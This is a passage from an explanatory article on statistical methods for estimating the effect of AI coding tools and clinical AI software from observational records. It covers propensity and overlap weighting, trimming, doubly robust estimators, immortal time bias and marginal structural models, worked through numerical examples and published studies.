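Suppose the original company of 1,000 reaches the 90% adoption that JetBrains reported, with 394 of its 400 busy developers and 506 of the other 600 using the tool. The ratio between the two groups' odds is still about twelve, but only six busy non-users remain, with a weight of 67 each. The 100 non-users in the company count as 33. (They may also have unusual reasons for holding out, which is a problem of confounding that no effective sample size will reveal.)

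Adding covariates that predict adoption moves the scores towards 0 and 1 and makes the weights more uneven. One such covariate is the invitation to a demonstration of the tool, which half the original company received by lottery. Weighting on workload alone gives effective sample sizes of 283 users and 426 non-users. Adding the invitation reduces these to 135 and 305, although it removes no bias. With enough covariates, a logistic model may separate users from non-users perfectly.

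Dropping every strong predictor wouldn't solve this. Leaving workload out would give all the company's developers the same score and the largest possible effective sample size, but the estimate would return to 3.74. Li and colleagues favour a rich score model and treat its complexity as a trade-off between bias and variance.

### What truncating, trimming and overlap weights change

The simplest remedy is to truncate, or cap, the weights. With a cap of 20, the two non-users in the new team count as 40 people instead of 100. But the team's users still count as 100, so the weighted users and non-users no longer match, and the estimate rises to 1.37. The cap improves precision but brings back some of the confounding that the weights were meant to remove.

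Trimming drops people with extreme scores. In *Moving the Goalposts*, Crump, Hotz and colleagues (2006) worked out which subsample allows the most precise estimate of an average effect. In the published version, *Dealing with limited overlap in estimation of average treatment effects* (2009), they recommend discarding everyone with an estimated score outside the range 0.1 to 0.9, a rule of thumb that approximates this subsample well for many distributions. For the company, this rule removes the new team and gives an estimate of 1.1 for the remaining 1,000 developers.

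*Nonparametric tests for treatment effect heterogeneity in observational studies* (2021) describes another common rule, which drops users whose scores exceed the highest score among non-users, and non-users whose scores fall below the lowest score among users. This rule would keep the whole team because two of its members did not use the tool. If those two had used it, the rule would drop all 100 members. After trimming by either rule, the analyst should refit the score model to the people who remain.

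Overlap weights (1 − e for users and e for non-users) reduce the influence of extreme scores gradually, and none can exceed 1. In the original company the calculation is:

- Busy: 300 × 0.25 = 75 weighted users and 100 × 0.75 = 75 weighted non-users
- Less busy: 120 × 0.8 = 96 weighted users and 480 × 0.2 = 96 weighted non-users
- Effect: (75 × 2 + 96 × 0.5) ÷ 171 = 1.16

This lies between the ATE of 1.1 and the ATT of 1.57. It is the average effect for a population in which each developer counts in proportion to e(1 − e), which is greatest at a score of 0.5. Li and colleagues show that, if outcomes are equally variable everywhere, overlap weights give the smallest large-sample variance of any weights that balance the two groups. This is because the data contain the most information about the tool's effect in groups of developers split evenly between users and non-users, and overlap weights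 count each group in proportion to that information.

The table compares the methods in the enlarged company, where the true ATE is 1.09.

| Method | New team's size after weighting | Effective non-users | Estimate | Population it describes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse-propensity weights | 100 on each side | 165 | 1.09 | All 1,100 developers |
| Weights capped at 20 | 100 users, 40 non-users | 343 | 1.37 | Different for users and non-users |
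| Trimming to 0.1–0.9 | 0 | 426 | 1.10 | The original 1,000 |
| Overlap weights | 2 on each side | 387 | 1.16 | Mainly developers who could go either way |

Three of these estimates are close together because of the numbers chosen for this example. At 90% adoption, trimming to 0.1–0.9 would remove every busy developer in the original company, and the estimate would be 0.5. Overlap weights would give 0.60, almost the same as the effect on current non-users, 0.59. The ATE would still be 1.1. Two companies with identical developers and the same tool could therefore report quite different overlap-weighted effects just because one adopted the tool earlier.

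Trimmed estimates also depend on where the analyst sets the limits. When Li and colleagues compared the health spending of White and Hispanic Americans, the weighted gap was $699 with everyone included. Keeping only people with scores within 0.01–0.99 gave $611, 0.05–0.95 gave $1,326 and 0.1–0.9 gave $1,171. Trimming can also reduce precision when one group is much larger than the other, as is increasingly the case when AI tool users outnumber non-users. In a calculation with one group 20 times the size of the other, ordinary weights gave 2.48 times the variance of an unweighted comparison, trimming gave 3.31 times and overlap weights gave 1.06 times.

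Even so, *Comparing Experimental and Nonexperimental Methods* (2024) concludes that where overlap is poor, trimming often matters more than the choice of estimator. The objection to trimming is that people with extreme weights are valuable, since the two non-users are the company's only direct evidence of what the new team would merge without the tool. Dropping them may give a precise estimate for everyone else, but that doesn't help if management wants to know about the new team.

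A company could instead report the trimmed estimate with a plausible range for the effect on the people it excludes. *A Sensitivity Approach to Causal Inference Under Limited Overlap* (2025) develops this idea by splitting the ATE into the effect inside the region of good overlap and the effect outside it. For example, if the company believes the tool adds between 0 and 3 changes a week for the new team, the ATE for all 1,100 developers is between 1.0 and 1.27.

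### Why overlap weights balance the means exactly

When the scores come from a logistic regression, overlap weights make the mean of every covariate in the model identical for users and non-users. This follows from how the regression chooses its coefficients. Maximum likelihood, the standard method, makes the following sum zero for each covariate x, where ê is the estimated score:

Σ x(Z − ê) = 0

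Each user contributes x(1 − ê) to the sum and each non-user contributes −xê. Moving the non-users to the other side gives

Σ x(1 − ê) over users = Σ xê over non-users

These are the overlap-weighted totals of x. The model's constant term is a covariate equal to 1 for everyone, so the two groups' total weights are equal as well. Dividing each group's total of x by its total weight therefore gives equal means.

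With overlap weights, the balance holds even if the logistic model is wrong, so an SMD of zero is not evidence that the model is right. The balance also applies only to terms in the model, so Li and colleagues recommend adding interactions and powers of the covariates that are likely to affect the outcome. However, *Estimating returns to special education* (2021) warns that overlap-weighted estimates are still sensitive to errors in the propensity model.

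### Small errors in extreme scores

In the earlier example, a poor model that gave busy developers a score of 0.70 instead of 0.75 raised the company's normalised estimate from 1.1 to 1.36. When scores are close to 0 or 1, a much smaller error does more harm. Tan (2007), in *Comment*, gives the example of a true score of 0.01 that a model estimates as 0.001. The absolute error is only 0.009, but the weight is ten times too large.

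In the enlarged company, a model that gave the new team a score of 0.99 instead of 0.98 would double the weight of each of the team's two non-users to 100, and the estimate would fall from 1.09 to 0.68. A balance table would reveal the mistake, because the team would make up 9% of the weighted users and 17% of the weighted non-users.

Regression avoids extreme weights by predicting the missing outcomes. But to predict the new team's output without the tool, it has to rely mostly on developers outside the team. Tan calls this implicit extrapolation and argues that large weights at least make the uncertainty visible.

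### The doubly robust estimator

A doubly robust estimator combines a score model with an outcome model. The outcome model predicts output from the covariates, with the tool as m₁(X) and without it as m₀(X). The estimator averages these predictions over everyone and then uses weights to correct their errors:

- With the tool: mean of [ m₁(X) + Z(Y − m₁(X)) ÷ ê(X) ]
- Without the tool: mean of [ m₀(X) + (1 − Z)(Y − m₀(X)) ÷ (1 − ê(X)) ]

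The difference between the two is the estimated ATE. In large samples it is right if either model is right. *Doubly robust estimation of average treatment effect revisited* (2020) proves this case by case, but a single expression covers both cases. Let e(X) be the true score and μ₁(X) the true mean output with the tool. If there is no unmeasured confounding, the bias of the first line is

E[ (e(X)/ê(X) − 1) × (μ₁(X) − m₁(X)) ]

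The first factor is zero if the score model is right and the second is zero if the outcome model is right, so the product is zero if either model is right.

If the outcome model for the original company ignores workload, it predicts 6.43 merged changes with the tool and 2.69 without it for everyone. Used alone, it would estimate the effect as 3.74, the plain gap between users and non-users. Weighting the prediction errors by the correct propensity scores fixes this. Busy users merge 1.57 more changes than predicted and less busy users 3.93 fewer, so the weighted correction is 0.4 × 1.57 − 0.6 × 3.93 = −1.73, and the corrected average with the tool is 6.43 − 1.73 = 4.7. The same calculation for non-users gives 3.6, so the estimated effect is 1.1. If instead the outcome model is right and the score model gives everyone 0.42, the correction is zero and the estimate is again 1.1.

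If both models omit workload, the estimate is 3.74. They must omit it if nobody recorded it. *Causal inference for data centric engineering* (2022) states more generally that doubly robust estimation does not help when the measured covariates are insufficient.

### Two slightly wrong models

In practice both models are usually a little wrong. Kang and Schafer (2007), in *Demystifying Double Robustness*, tested this case by estimating a population mean of 210 when half the outcomes were missing. Estimating what everyone's average output would be with a tool, using data only from its users, is the same problem. Four covariates determined both the outcomes and which of them were missing, but the analyst saw only distorted versions of those covariates.

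The resulting models appeared to fit well. In one sample of 200, the outcome model explained 81% of the variance, and each wrong model's predictions had a correlation of about 0.9 with the correct model's. The table shows the errors over 1,000 samples of 1,000 people each. The root mean squared error measures the typical size of an error, with extra weight on large ones.

| Method | Root mean squared error, both models right | Root mean squared error, both slightly wrong | Median error, both slightly wrong |
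|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse-propensity weighting | 1.81 | 12.10 | 2.80 |
| Regression alone | 1.17 | 1.72 | 1.15 |
| Doubly robust, as above | 1.17 | 157.21 | 5.32 |
| Doubly robust, with score groups as covariates | 1.17 | 2.10 | 1.56 |

With both models slightly wrong, the standard doubly robust estimator was far worse than either of the simpler methods. Its root mean squared error rose from 12.96 with 200 people to 157.21 with 1,000. The last method in the table puts people into five groups by score and adds the groups to the regression, so it never divides by a score. It did much better than the standard estimator, but not as well as regression alone.

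Robins, Sued and colleagues (2007), in *Comment*, blamed the extreme weights. When they repeated the simulation, two of the 1,000 samples caused much of the error. In one, a single person with a true weight of 38.7 had an estimated weight of 17,068, and the doubly robust estimate of the mean was −2,213. Bad luck in these two samples is only part of the explanation, because without them the estimates still had a standard deviation of about 30, compared with 1.5 for regression.

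Robins and colleagues' second argument is stronger. They reversed the simulation so that the analyst saw only the outcomes that were originally missing. With both models wrong, regression now had a typical error of 5.2, compared with 3.0 to 3.4 for the doubly robust methods. They suggested that luck or "cherry-picking" had favoured regression in the original design. They also recommended "bounded" doubly robust estimators, which cannot produce impossible values such as a probability above 1. In their rerun of the original design, these reduced the typical error from 84 to between 2.8 and 3.8.

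Kang and Schafer (2007) replied in *Rejoinder* that they had modelled the example on a study of dieting and had expected the doubly robust methods to perform best. Regression did well because its positive and negative errors happened to cancel out. They did not recommend using regression uncritically, and agreed that doubly robust methods work well in many situations. They also liked the proposal in Tsiatis and Davidian's *Comment* (2007) to use weighting for people with moderate propensity scores and regression predictions for those with very small ones.

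Much of the disagreement disappears when no score is extreme. Kang and Schafer's first paper reports that a doubly robust method did slightly better than a purely model-based one in an earlier analysis of a clinical trial, where the smallest estimated scores were 0.07 and 0.14. A doubly robust estimate is a sensible default for the original company, whose scores are 0.2 and 0.75. If 98% of a team at a company uses the tool, the analyst should at least use a bounded version and compare it with regression alone.

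### Balancing weights and machine-learned scores

The balancing weights described earlier avoid some errors in the score model, but they cannot make up for a lack of non-users. To balance membership of the new team exactly, its two non-users must receive one-eleventh of the total weight, whatever method the software uses. If workload must also balance exactly, the effective number of non-users cannot exceed 165.

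Machine-learning methods such as boosting can find interactions that a logistic model misses. When Greg Ridgeway and Daniel McCaffrey added an interaction to Kang and Schafer's simulated data, weighted and doubly robust methods using propensity scores estimated by boosting strongly outperformed regression. Kang and Schafer thought the comparison unfair, because the analyst could improve the score model but not the outcome model. Adding the one missing interaction to the regression removed nearly all its bias.

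A flexible model can also overfit the data on who used the tool, giving users scores near 1 and non-users scores near 0. Everyone then has a weight close to 1, so the effective sample size looks good even though the weights adjust for almost nothing.

Cross-fitting guards against this. The analyst divides the developers into, say, five groups and predicts the scores and outcomes in each group with models fitted to the other four, so that no developer's own choice or output influences the prediction for that developer.

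Cross-fitting works well with doubly robust estimation because the bias is a product of the errors in the weights and the outcome predictions. If every weight is wrong by 10% and every outcome prediction by 0.5 changes a week, the bias in mean output with the tool is at most 0.05. Machine-learning models usually approach the truth more slowly than a correctly specified regression as the sample grows. Robins and colleagues note that this slower rate is acceptable if the errors in both models shrink faster than n to the power −1/4, where n is the sample size. Cutting each error tenfold may then take almost 10,000 times as much data, compared with 100 times as much for a correct regression.

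Doubly robust estimation, which combines two models, does not fix poor overlap. *Triple Difference Designs with Heterogeneous Treatment Effects* (2025) reports simulations in which the groups differed greatly in age. Both weighted and doubly robust estimates were very imprecise until the analyst trimmed the sample. *A Sensitivity Approach to Causal Inference Under Limited Overlap* also shows doubly robust estimates with wide, unstable confidence intervals.

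Evidence specific to AI adoption is thin. Agyekum (2026), in *Does the AI Productivity Dividend Diminish?*, tested a doubly robust method on artificial firm data in which the true effects were known. For firms using one or two AI applications, the true productivity gain was 8.17%, the doubly robust estimate was 8.29% and a simple comparison of changes over time gave 8.11%. For heavier users, the figures were 8.15%, 8.13% and 7.95%. The doubly robust estimate was closer to the truth only for the heavier users, and every difference was within the range of chance. Selection into AI use was mild in these data, so the test is weak evidence of how the method would perform in a company where adoption depends strongly on workload.

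Robins and colleagues suggest fitting many score models and many outcome models, then calculating the doubly robust estimate for every pair. If a score model is right, for example, the estimates that use it should differ only by chance, whichever outcome model it is paired with. They advise against relying on any single estimate when the weights are extreme and the estimates vary widely.

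## Changing tools, partial use and contaminated comparison groups

Every formula so far has given each developer two potential outcomes, one with the tool and one without it. This is possible only under two assumptions:

- **Consistency.** "Using the tool" means one thing, and so does "not using it", at least as far as the outcome is concerned.
- **No interference.** A developer's output does not depend on whether other people use the tool.

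*A First Course in Causal Inference* notes that Donald Rubin combined the two assumptions in 1980 as the stable unit treatment value assumption (SUTVA). Consistency does not require everyone to use the tool identically. According to *Toward New Directions in Human Biology*, differences are harmless if they do not meaningfully change the effect on the outcome. The editor's colour scheme is presumably harmless, but accepting single lines of code and handing over whole tasks are probably different treatments.

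*Extending the sufficient component cause model* points out that the treatment must also have the same effect on a person however that person came to receive it. This requirement is a problem for a company deciding whether to make a tool compulsory, because developers who are required to use it may open it only once a day to satisfy a manager. The effect of compulsory use could then be much smaller than an estimate based on volunteers, even if the weights balance every confounder.

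### New models and occasional users

An AI tool can change in the middle of a study. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. The developers used two AI coding tools, Cursor and Claude Code, and three new models came out during the study. The usage logs do not record which model a developer was using. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer also set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year.

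An estimate that pools several versions of a tool averages their effects. Suppose the tool adds 0.7 merged changes a week until an update halfway through the study, and 1.5 afterwards. A correctly weighted estimate for the whole period is 1.1. That is accurate for the study period but 0.4 too low for a company deciding whether to buy the current version. If the update had made the tool worse, the estimate would be too high.

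Splitting the study at the release date gives an estimate for each version, provided enough non-users remain. He et al. tested whether AI users gained more than non-users after each release and found no significant difference. But only 36 developers were still working without AI after the last release, so the test could easily have missed a real improvement.

A yes-or-no treatment also groups a developer who opened the tool once with one who uses it all day. If half the users gain 2 changes a week and the other half rarely open the tool and gain nothing, the estimate is 1 change a week, which understates the effect of regular use. Merlino, Blue and colleagues (2026) report in *Accelerating ambient AI scribe enterprise-scale deployment* that even established users of an AI note-taking tool at the Cleveland Clinic used it in only 70% of eligible appointments. A stricter definition of use avoids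 understating the effect, but it selects people partly by how well the tool worked for them.

### Colleagues who review AI-written code

At the company with the mandate, pull requests grew to 3.1 times their early-2025 level, while the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times. The average load per reviewer therefore about doubled, and some of that load probably fell on people who did not use AI.

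Suppose the extra reviewing in the invented company reduces every developer's output by 0.4 merged changes a week. Users and non-users lose the same amount, so the weighted estimate stays at 1.1 and does not reflect the loss. If only the non-users do the extra reviewing, their weighted average falls from 3.6 to 3.2 and the estimate rises to 1.5, even though the tool doesn't help anyone more than before.

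Interference can also make the estimate too low. If users share AI-written tests that save their colleagues time, non-users' output rises and the gap between the two groups shrinks. Comparing whole teams instead of individuals reduces both errors when most reviewing and sharing happens inside a team, but leaves far fewer units to compare.

### Private use and faulty records

Some developers without the company's tool will be using a different one on a private subscription. Others use the company's tool without appearing in its logs. If these errors are unrelated to output and the effect is the same for everyone, then

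estimate = true effect × (share of real users among recorded users − share of real users among recorded non-users)

If 30% of recorded non-users privately use an equally effective tool, the company's estimate falls from 1.1 to 1.1 × (1 − 0.3) = 0.77. If the company also counts everyone with a licence as a user, and only 80% of them ever use the tool, the estimate falls to 1.1 × (0.8 − 0.3) = 0.55.

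Even with private use, the figure of 0.77 shows what the company's tool adds to whatever developers would use otherwise, which is relevant to renewing the licences. It does not show the effect of using AI compared with using none. Taking controls from a year earlier, before such tools were common, avoids the contamination but compares work from different periods.

He and colleagues checked their usage logs against a label that the company puts on pull requests it attributes to AI. Of the 113 developers who had never used AI according to the logs, 36 had written at least one labelled pull request. Of the 451 recorded adopters, 87 had done so before their first recorded month of use. Counting these months as use raised the estimated increase in monthly pull requests from 42% to 51%, so they consider the original estimate conservative.

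Part of that rise may occur because high output makes recorded AI use more likely. The correction counts a developer as using AI in any month with at least one labelled pull request, so a developer who opens more pull requests has more chances of being counted. If each pull request had a 5% chance of receiving a label, a month with 10 pull requests would have a 40% chance of counting as AI use, and a month with 40 would have an 87% chance. A record of use that does not depend on the outcome would avoid this problem.

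### Comparing heavy users with light users

When few non-users remain, an analyst may compare heavy users with light users instead. But people decide how much to use a tool as their work progresses, so this comparison brings back the selection bias that weighting was meant to remove.

In *Intuition to Evidence*, Kumar, Khare and colleagues (2025) studied 300 engineers at their company, which had built an AI assistant called DeputyDev. They compared the code shipped by the 30 heaviest and the 30 lightest users before and after the company introduced code generation.

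| Group | Lines shipped, January–March 2025 | Lines shipped, May–July 2025 | Reported change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 heaviest users | 168,676 | 272,191 | +61.3% |
| 30 lightest users | 253,332 | 224,282 | −11.4% |

Kumar and colleagues call the gap of 72.7 percentage points a "robust treatment effect". They argue that differences in ability cannot explain it because they matched the groups on earlier productivity. But in their own data, the lightest users had shipped 50% more code than the heaviest users before the tool arrived.

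The heavy users started out behind the light users. Groups that start unusually low or high tend to move back toward their normal level, because some of the difference is temporary. Suppose both groups normally ship about 211,000 lines in three months, the average of the two starting figures, and both returned to that level. The heavy users' output would rise by 25% and the light users' would fall by 17%, a gap of 42 points even if the tool had no effect. This is an extreme case, because some of the difference was probably lasting, but chance variation of this kind could account for a good part of the result.

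Kumar and colleagues chose the groups by how much engineers used the tool after it arrived, so better matching would not have solved the problem. An engineer with a large feature to build between May and July would send the assistant many requests and also ship a lot of code. The heavy group had to use the tool steadily throughout the period, while the light group could include people whose use declined because they went on leave or moved to other work.

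The outcome also partly measures the treatment, because it counts lines that the AI wrote. The heavy users merged about 150,000 AI-written lines, but their total rose by only about 104,000. If all the AI-written lines date from the same three months, the heavy users shipped 28% less code from other sources. This does not mean they did less work, but the line count cannot measure how much more they did.

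He et al. found a similar pattern, in which output roughly tripled among the heaviest quarter of users and did not change among light users. They treat this pattern as purely descriptive, because high productivity may cause heavy use as well as result from it.

Weighting can handle different amounts of use. Robins, Hernan and Brumback (2000), in *Marginal Structural Models and Causal Inference in Epidemiology*, weight each person by the overall probability of their dose (here, their amount of use) divided by its probability given their covariates. For a continuous dose, they use probability densities, and omitting the numerator would give the estimate infinite variance. An unrecorded deadline in June would still bias the estimate if it affected both tool use and the outcome.

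### When to start the clock

In a randomised trial, researchers check eligibility, assign the treatment and start counting outcomes at the same moment, called time zero. In company records, these steps can be months apart. *Identifying and avoiding design related biases in observational studies* (Hansford, Islam and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of 200 observational drug studies in which over 75% had at least one avoidable bias from such a mismatch in timing.

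One result is immortal time, a period during which members of one group could not have had the outcome. Suppose a company gives 1,000 developers access to a tool on 1 January and wants to know whether the tool makes them less likely to leave. Suppose also that the tool has no effect on whether they leave.

- By 1 July, 100 developers have left, none of whom had used the tool.
- On 1 July, 450 of the remaining 900 start using it.
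- By 31 December, 45 of the 450 users and 45 of the 450 non-users have left.

Only people who stayed until July could become users. An analyst who counts departures from January, and calls everyone who used the tool that year a user, therefore counts everyone who left before July as a non-user. On this count, 45 of 450 users left (10%), compared with 145 of 550 non-users (26%), so the tool appears to cut departures by more than half. Counting from 1 July gives 10% in both groups. Weighting on covariates measured in January would not correct the error, because the two groups need not differ in any of them.

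Immortal time can have a large effect on results. Hansford and colleagues describe a study of chemotherapy for ovarian cancer that analysed the same question in several ways. The hazard ratio, which compares the rates at which an outcome occurs, was 0.56 in the analysis with immortal time and 1.12 in an analysis that imitated a trial. The second figure was compatible with the result of an actual trial.

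*Partitioning Time in Target Trial Emulation* (2026) points out that immortal time can also affect outcomes other than death or departure. In a study of how long coding tasks take, it could make an AI tool look worse. A developer who finishes a task in two days has little time to start using the tool on it, so quick tasks tend to count as tasks done without AI.

### Imitating a specific trial

In target trial emulation, the analyst avoids these errors by first describing the randomised trial that would answer the question, then copying each part of it with the available records.

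| Part of the trial | What the company would do in a trial | What it does with its records |
|---|---|---|
| Eligibility | Admit developers employed on 1 July who have never used the tool | Apply the same rule, using earlier logs |
| Treatments | Start on 1 July, or do not start then | Classify developers by their use on that day |
| Assignment | Draw lots | Weight on covariates recorded before 1 July |
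| Follow-up | Count from 1 July to 31 December | Count over the same dates |
| Outcome | Record who leaves | Use personnel records |
| Effect | Compare starting with not starting, whatever people do later | Make the same comparison |

Admitting only new users matters because a group of current users excludes people who tried the tool and gave it up. Hansford and colleagues give the example of hormone therapy. An observational study of women already taking it suggested a lower risk of heart disease, but a later trial found a higher risk. When researchers reanalysed the observational data by comparing women who started the therapy with women who did not, they also found a higher risk.

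Sometimes the treatments are indistinguishable at time zero. If the company compares starting by 1 July with never starting, for instance, all 1,000 developers could still follow either plan on 1 January. The clone-censor-weight method therefore enters a copy of each developer in both groups. It removes a copy when the developer departs from that copy's plan, and gives more weight to the remaining copies of similar developers.

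In the example, the 100 early departures count in both groups. On 1 July, each group loses 450 copies, so each of the 450 remaining copies gets a weight of 2. Both groups then have 100 + 45 × 2 = 190 departures out of 1,000, or 19%, which correctly shows no effect. *Partitioning Time in Target Trial Emulation* warns that this method can be biased when treatment comes before the outcome within the same time interval, and proposes a modification. Monthly records can have this problem, because a developer may start using a tool and leave in the same month.

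Copying a trial's design does not replace its lottery, so the weights still have to remove the confounding.

### When use changes from month to month

The trial above compares starting to use the tool with not starting, as a single decision. Many companies want to know the effect of continued use, but developers can change their use from month to month. If a productive month makes a developer more likely to use the tool in the next one, past output is a confounder for later use. But earlier use may have caused the productive month, so past output may also be a mediator.

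Suppose 800 developers have access to an AI tool for two months, and a lottery decides which half use it in the first month. Of these users, 75% have high output that month, compared with 25% of non-users. In the second month, developers choose for themselves whether to use the tool. Of those who had high output in the first month, 75% use it, compared with 25% of the rest. Baseline output in the second month is 4 changes a week. High output in the first month adds 4 changes a week, because it makes later work easier, and using the tool in the second month adds 1.

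If everyone used the tool in both months, average output in the second month would be 4 + 0.75 × 4 + 1 = 8. If nobody used it in either month, the average would be 4 + 0.25 × 4 = 5. The true effect of continuous use is therefore 3.

| Use of the tool | First-month output | Developers | Changes per week in second month | Probability of that use | Weight | Weighted developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
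| Both months | High | 225 | 9 | 0.5 × 0.75 | 2.67 | 600 |
| Both months | Low | 25 | 5 | 0.5 × 0.25 | 8 | 200 |
| Neither month | High | 25 | 8 | 0.5 × 0.25 | 8 | 200 |
| Neither month | Low | 225 | 4 | 0.5 × 0.75 | 2.67 | 600 |

- **No adjustment:** 8.6 − 4.4 = 4.2. This is too high, because productive developers chose the tool more often in the second month.
- **Comparison at equal first-month output:** 9 − 8 = 1 and 5 − 4 = 1. This is too low, because it removes the gain that the tool produced through the first month.
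- **Weighting:** (600 × 9 + 200 × 5) ÷ 800 − (200 × 8 + 600 × 4) ÷ 800 = 8 − 5 = 3.

Weighting works because it uses first-month output only to model whether each developer chooses to use the tool in the second month. It doesn't hold first-month output fixed when comparing developers, so the estimate still includes the tool's effect on that output.

Ordinary adjustment can fail even more badly. In *Understanding Marginal Structural Models for Time-Varying Exposures*, Shinozaki and Suzuki (2020) constructed an example in which continuous treatment lowers the risk of an outcome by 18 percentage points. Treatment appears to raise the risk by 12 points without adjustment, and to have no effect after ordinary adjustment.

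*Marginal Structural Models to Estimate the Causal Effect of Zidovudine* (Hernán, Brumback and Robins, 2000) analyzes data from 2,178 men with HIV. Doctors tended to give zidovudine to sicker men, and the drug affected the blood-cell counts they used to judge how sick a man was. Treated men died at 3.6 times the rate of untreated men. Adjusting for their health at the start reduced the ratio to 2.3. Weighting month by month gave a ratio of 0.7 (confidence interval 0.6 to 1.0), which suggests that the drug reduced deaths.

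### Marginal structural models

Over K months, a developer's stabilised weight is a product with one factor for each month:

weight = ∏ [P(use in month k | earlier use) ÷ P(use in month k | earlier use, covariates up to that choice)]

"Use" here means the developer's actual choice that month, to use the tool or not. Without the probabilities in the numerator, the weights grow very quickly. If each monthly choice had a probability of 0.5, the weight after a year would be 2¹², or 4,096. Robins and colleagues therefore strongly recommend stabilising the weights by including these probabilities.

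Twelve months of using or not using a tool also allow 4,096 different histories, far too many to estimate an effect for each. A marginal structural model describes the potential outcomes with a simpler formula, such as

mean output = β₀ + β₁ × number of months of use

The analyst fits this formula to the weighted data. Shinozaki and Suzuki stress that the formula is separate from the model for the weights, and each can be wrong separately. For example, if the benefit levels off after three months, a straight line will be wrong even if the weights are perfect.

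The assumptions of no unmeasured confounding and overlap have to hold every month, given past use as well as the recorded covariates. Robins and colleagues advise against the method in studies of workers exposed to a chemical, because nobody who is off work can be exposed. The same problem arises with developers on leave, who cannot use an AI tool. Small errors in the score model also multiply from month to month. If each month's weight is 10% too large, the combined weight after a year is about three times its correct size.

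If some people leave before the end, the analysis needs a further weight based on the probability of staying, because those who remain may not be typical. To study an AI tool, the company would need monthly records of output, assigned work and tool use, with the assigned work recorded before the developer decides whether to use the tool. Analysts could then separate the effect of continued use from the tendency of productive developers to use the tool more.

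## Two weighted studies from medicine: mammography readers and AI scribes

Doctors often decide for themselves whether to use an AI tool, sometimes patient by patient, and hospital records show what they chose. Two studies have used overlap weights to estimate a tool's effect from such records. One evaluated software that helps radiologists read mammograms (breast X-rays), and the other evaluated an AI scribe, which drafts the clinical note from the conversation between clinician and patient.

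### Radiologists who chose case by case

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports on PRAIM, a study of the records of 461,818 women aged 50 to 69 who attended Germany's screening programme at 12 sites between July 2021 and February 2023. In this programme, two radiologists independently read each woman's images. If either finds them suspicious, several radiologists discuss the case and decide whether to recall her for further tests.

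The 119 radiologists could read each examination in their usual software or in an AI-supported viewer made by Vara, a company in Berlin. The viewer has two AI features:

- **Normal tags.** The AI tags the examinations it considers clearly unsuspicious, 57% of the total, as "normal" in the radiologist's list of cases.
- **A safety net.** If a radiologist judges an examination unsuspicious but the AI rates it among the most suspicious 1.5%, the viewer shows a warning and marks the area of concern.

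An examination belonged to the AI group if at least one of its two radiologists submitted the report through the AI viewer. The AI group had 260,739 women and the control group had 201,079. Both radiologists used the viewer for only 41% of the AI group, so the treatment combines full and partial use. Vara also updated the AI models three times during the study.

### A confounder discovered during the study

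The AI rated every examination before anyone read it, and radiologists could see which ones it had tagged normal before choosing which software to use. In feedback sessions during data collection, the researchers learned that some radiologists used the AI viewer to read the examinations tagged normal, then switched to their usual software for the rest.

The radiologists had practical reasons for this. The AI viewer could show all the tagged examinations one after another for quick reading. For part of the study it lacked synchronised zoom, which enlarges all four images at once and helps with suspicious cases. Annotations made in different viewers also didn't display well together, so radiologists preferred using the same software as their colleagues for cases they would probably have to discuss.

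As a result, the control group contained more of the women who were likely to have cancer. Radiologists used the AI viewer slightly more often for tagged examinations (59%) than for untagged ones (53%), and 2,836 of the 2,881 cancers were in untagged examinations. Even if the viewer had made no difference to detection in either kind of examination, the AI group would have appeared to find about 13% fewer cancers.

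Eisemann and colleagues had not anticipated this behaviour in their original analysis plan, so they changed the plan. They tried several statistical methods on simulated data and chose the only one that was both unbiased and precise enough, a simple regression with overlap weights. This is a better way to choose a method than comparing the methods' results on the real data.

### Two covariates from a causal graph

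The propensity score used only two covariates. The first is the reader set, meaning the particular combination of radiologists who read the examination. Radiologists differ both in how willingly they use AI and in how well they detect cancer, so the reader set is a confounder. The second is the AI's prediction, normal or not normal, which lies on this backdoor path:

use of the AI viewer ← normal tag ← cancer → detection

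Nobody can adjust for whether each woman has cancer, because screening misses some cases. But adjusting for the tag blocks the confounding path if the tag was the only information related to cancer that radiologists used to choose their software.

Eisemann and colleagues present the two covariates as the smallest set that their causal graph requires. The public record of the study's code, *Code & supporting documents for "Nationwide real-world implementation of AI"* (2024), lists the causal graph analysis as added in October 2024, during the third journal revision. Data collection had ended 20 months earlier, so the researchers may have used the graph to formalise a choice they had already made. The choice is still sensible, because the feedback sessions had identified the tag as the source of the problem. Adding age, breast density, screening round and the presence of a supervising radiologist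 to the score did not change the estimated effect on detection.

### How weighting changed the results

| Outcome | AI group, raw | Control group, raw | AI group, weighted | Control group, weighted | Weighted difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers detected per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 6.0 | 6.7 | 5.7 | +17.6% (5.7 to 30.8) |
| Women recalled per 1,000 | 44.5 | 38.4 | 37.4 | 38.3 | −2.5% (−6.5 to 1.7) |
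| Share of recalled women who had cancer | 14.5% | 15.6% | 17.9% | 14.9% | +20.5% (6.2 to 32.9) |

In the raw data, the AI group had 8% more detected cancers and 16% more recalls, which would be a poor trade-off. After weighting, it had 18% more detected cancers and about the same number of recalls.

The published counts make it possible to work out how much of this change comes from each covariate. They give the following rates per 1,000 examinations:

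| Examinations | Cancers, AI group | Cancers, control group | Recalls, AI group | Recalls, control group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tagged normal | 0.13 | 0.23 | 12.3 | 10.8 |
| Not tagged | 15.67 | 12.53 | 91.6 | 69.9 |

Weighting on the tag alone would give both groups the overall mix of 56.7% tagged and 43.3% untagged examinations:

- Cancers, AI group: 0.567 × 0.13 + 0.433 × 15.67 = 6.9
- Cancers, control group: 0.567 × 0.23 + 0.433 × 12.53 = 5.6

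Adjusting for the tag raises the estimated increase from 8% to 23%, and also adjusting for the reader set lowers it to 17.6%.

Weighting on the tag alone would make the AI group look worse on recalls, with 46.6 per 1,000 against 36.4, or 28% more. The radiologists who used the AI viewer most were probably also those who recalled the most women, with or without AI. The conclusion that the viewer does not increase recalls therefore depends entirely on including the reader set in the weighting, which compares examinations read by the same radiologists.

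Of the 547 reader sets, 387 appear in the AI group and 485 in the control group, so only the 325 that appear in both allow such a comparison. Overlap weights give almost no influence to a set that always or never used the AI viewer. The 17.6% is therefore an estimate for radiologists who used both kinds of software, and it may not apply to those who never used the AI viewer or used it for everything.

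### Confounding that may remain

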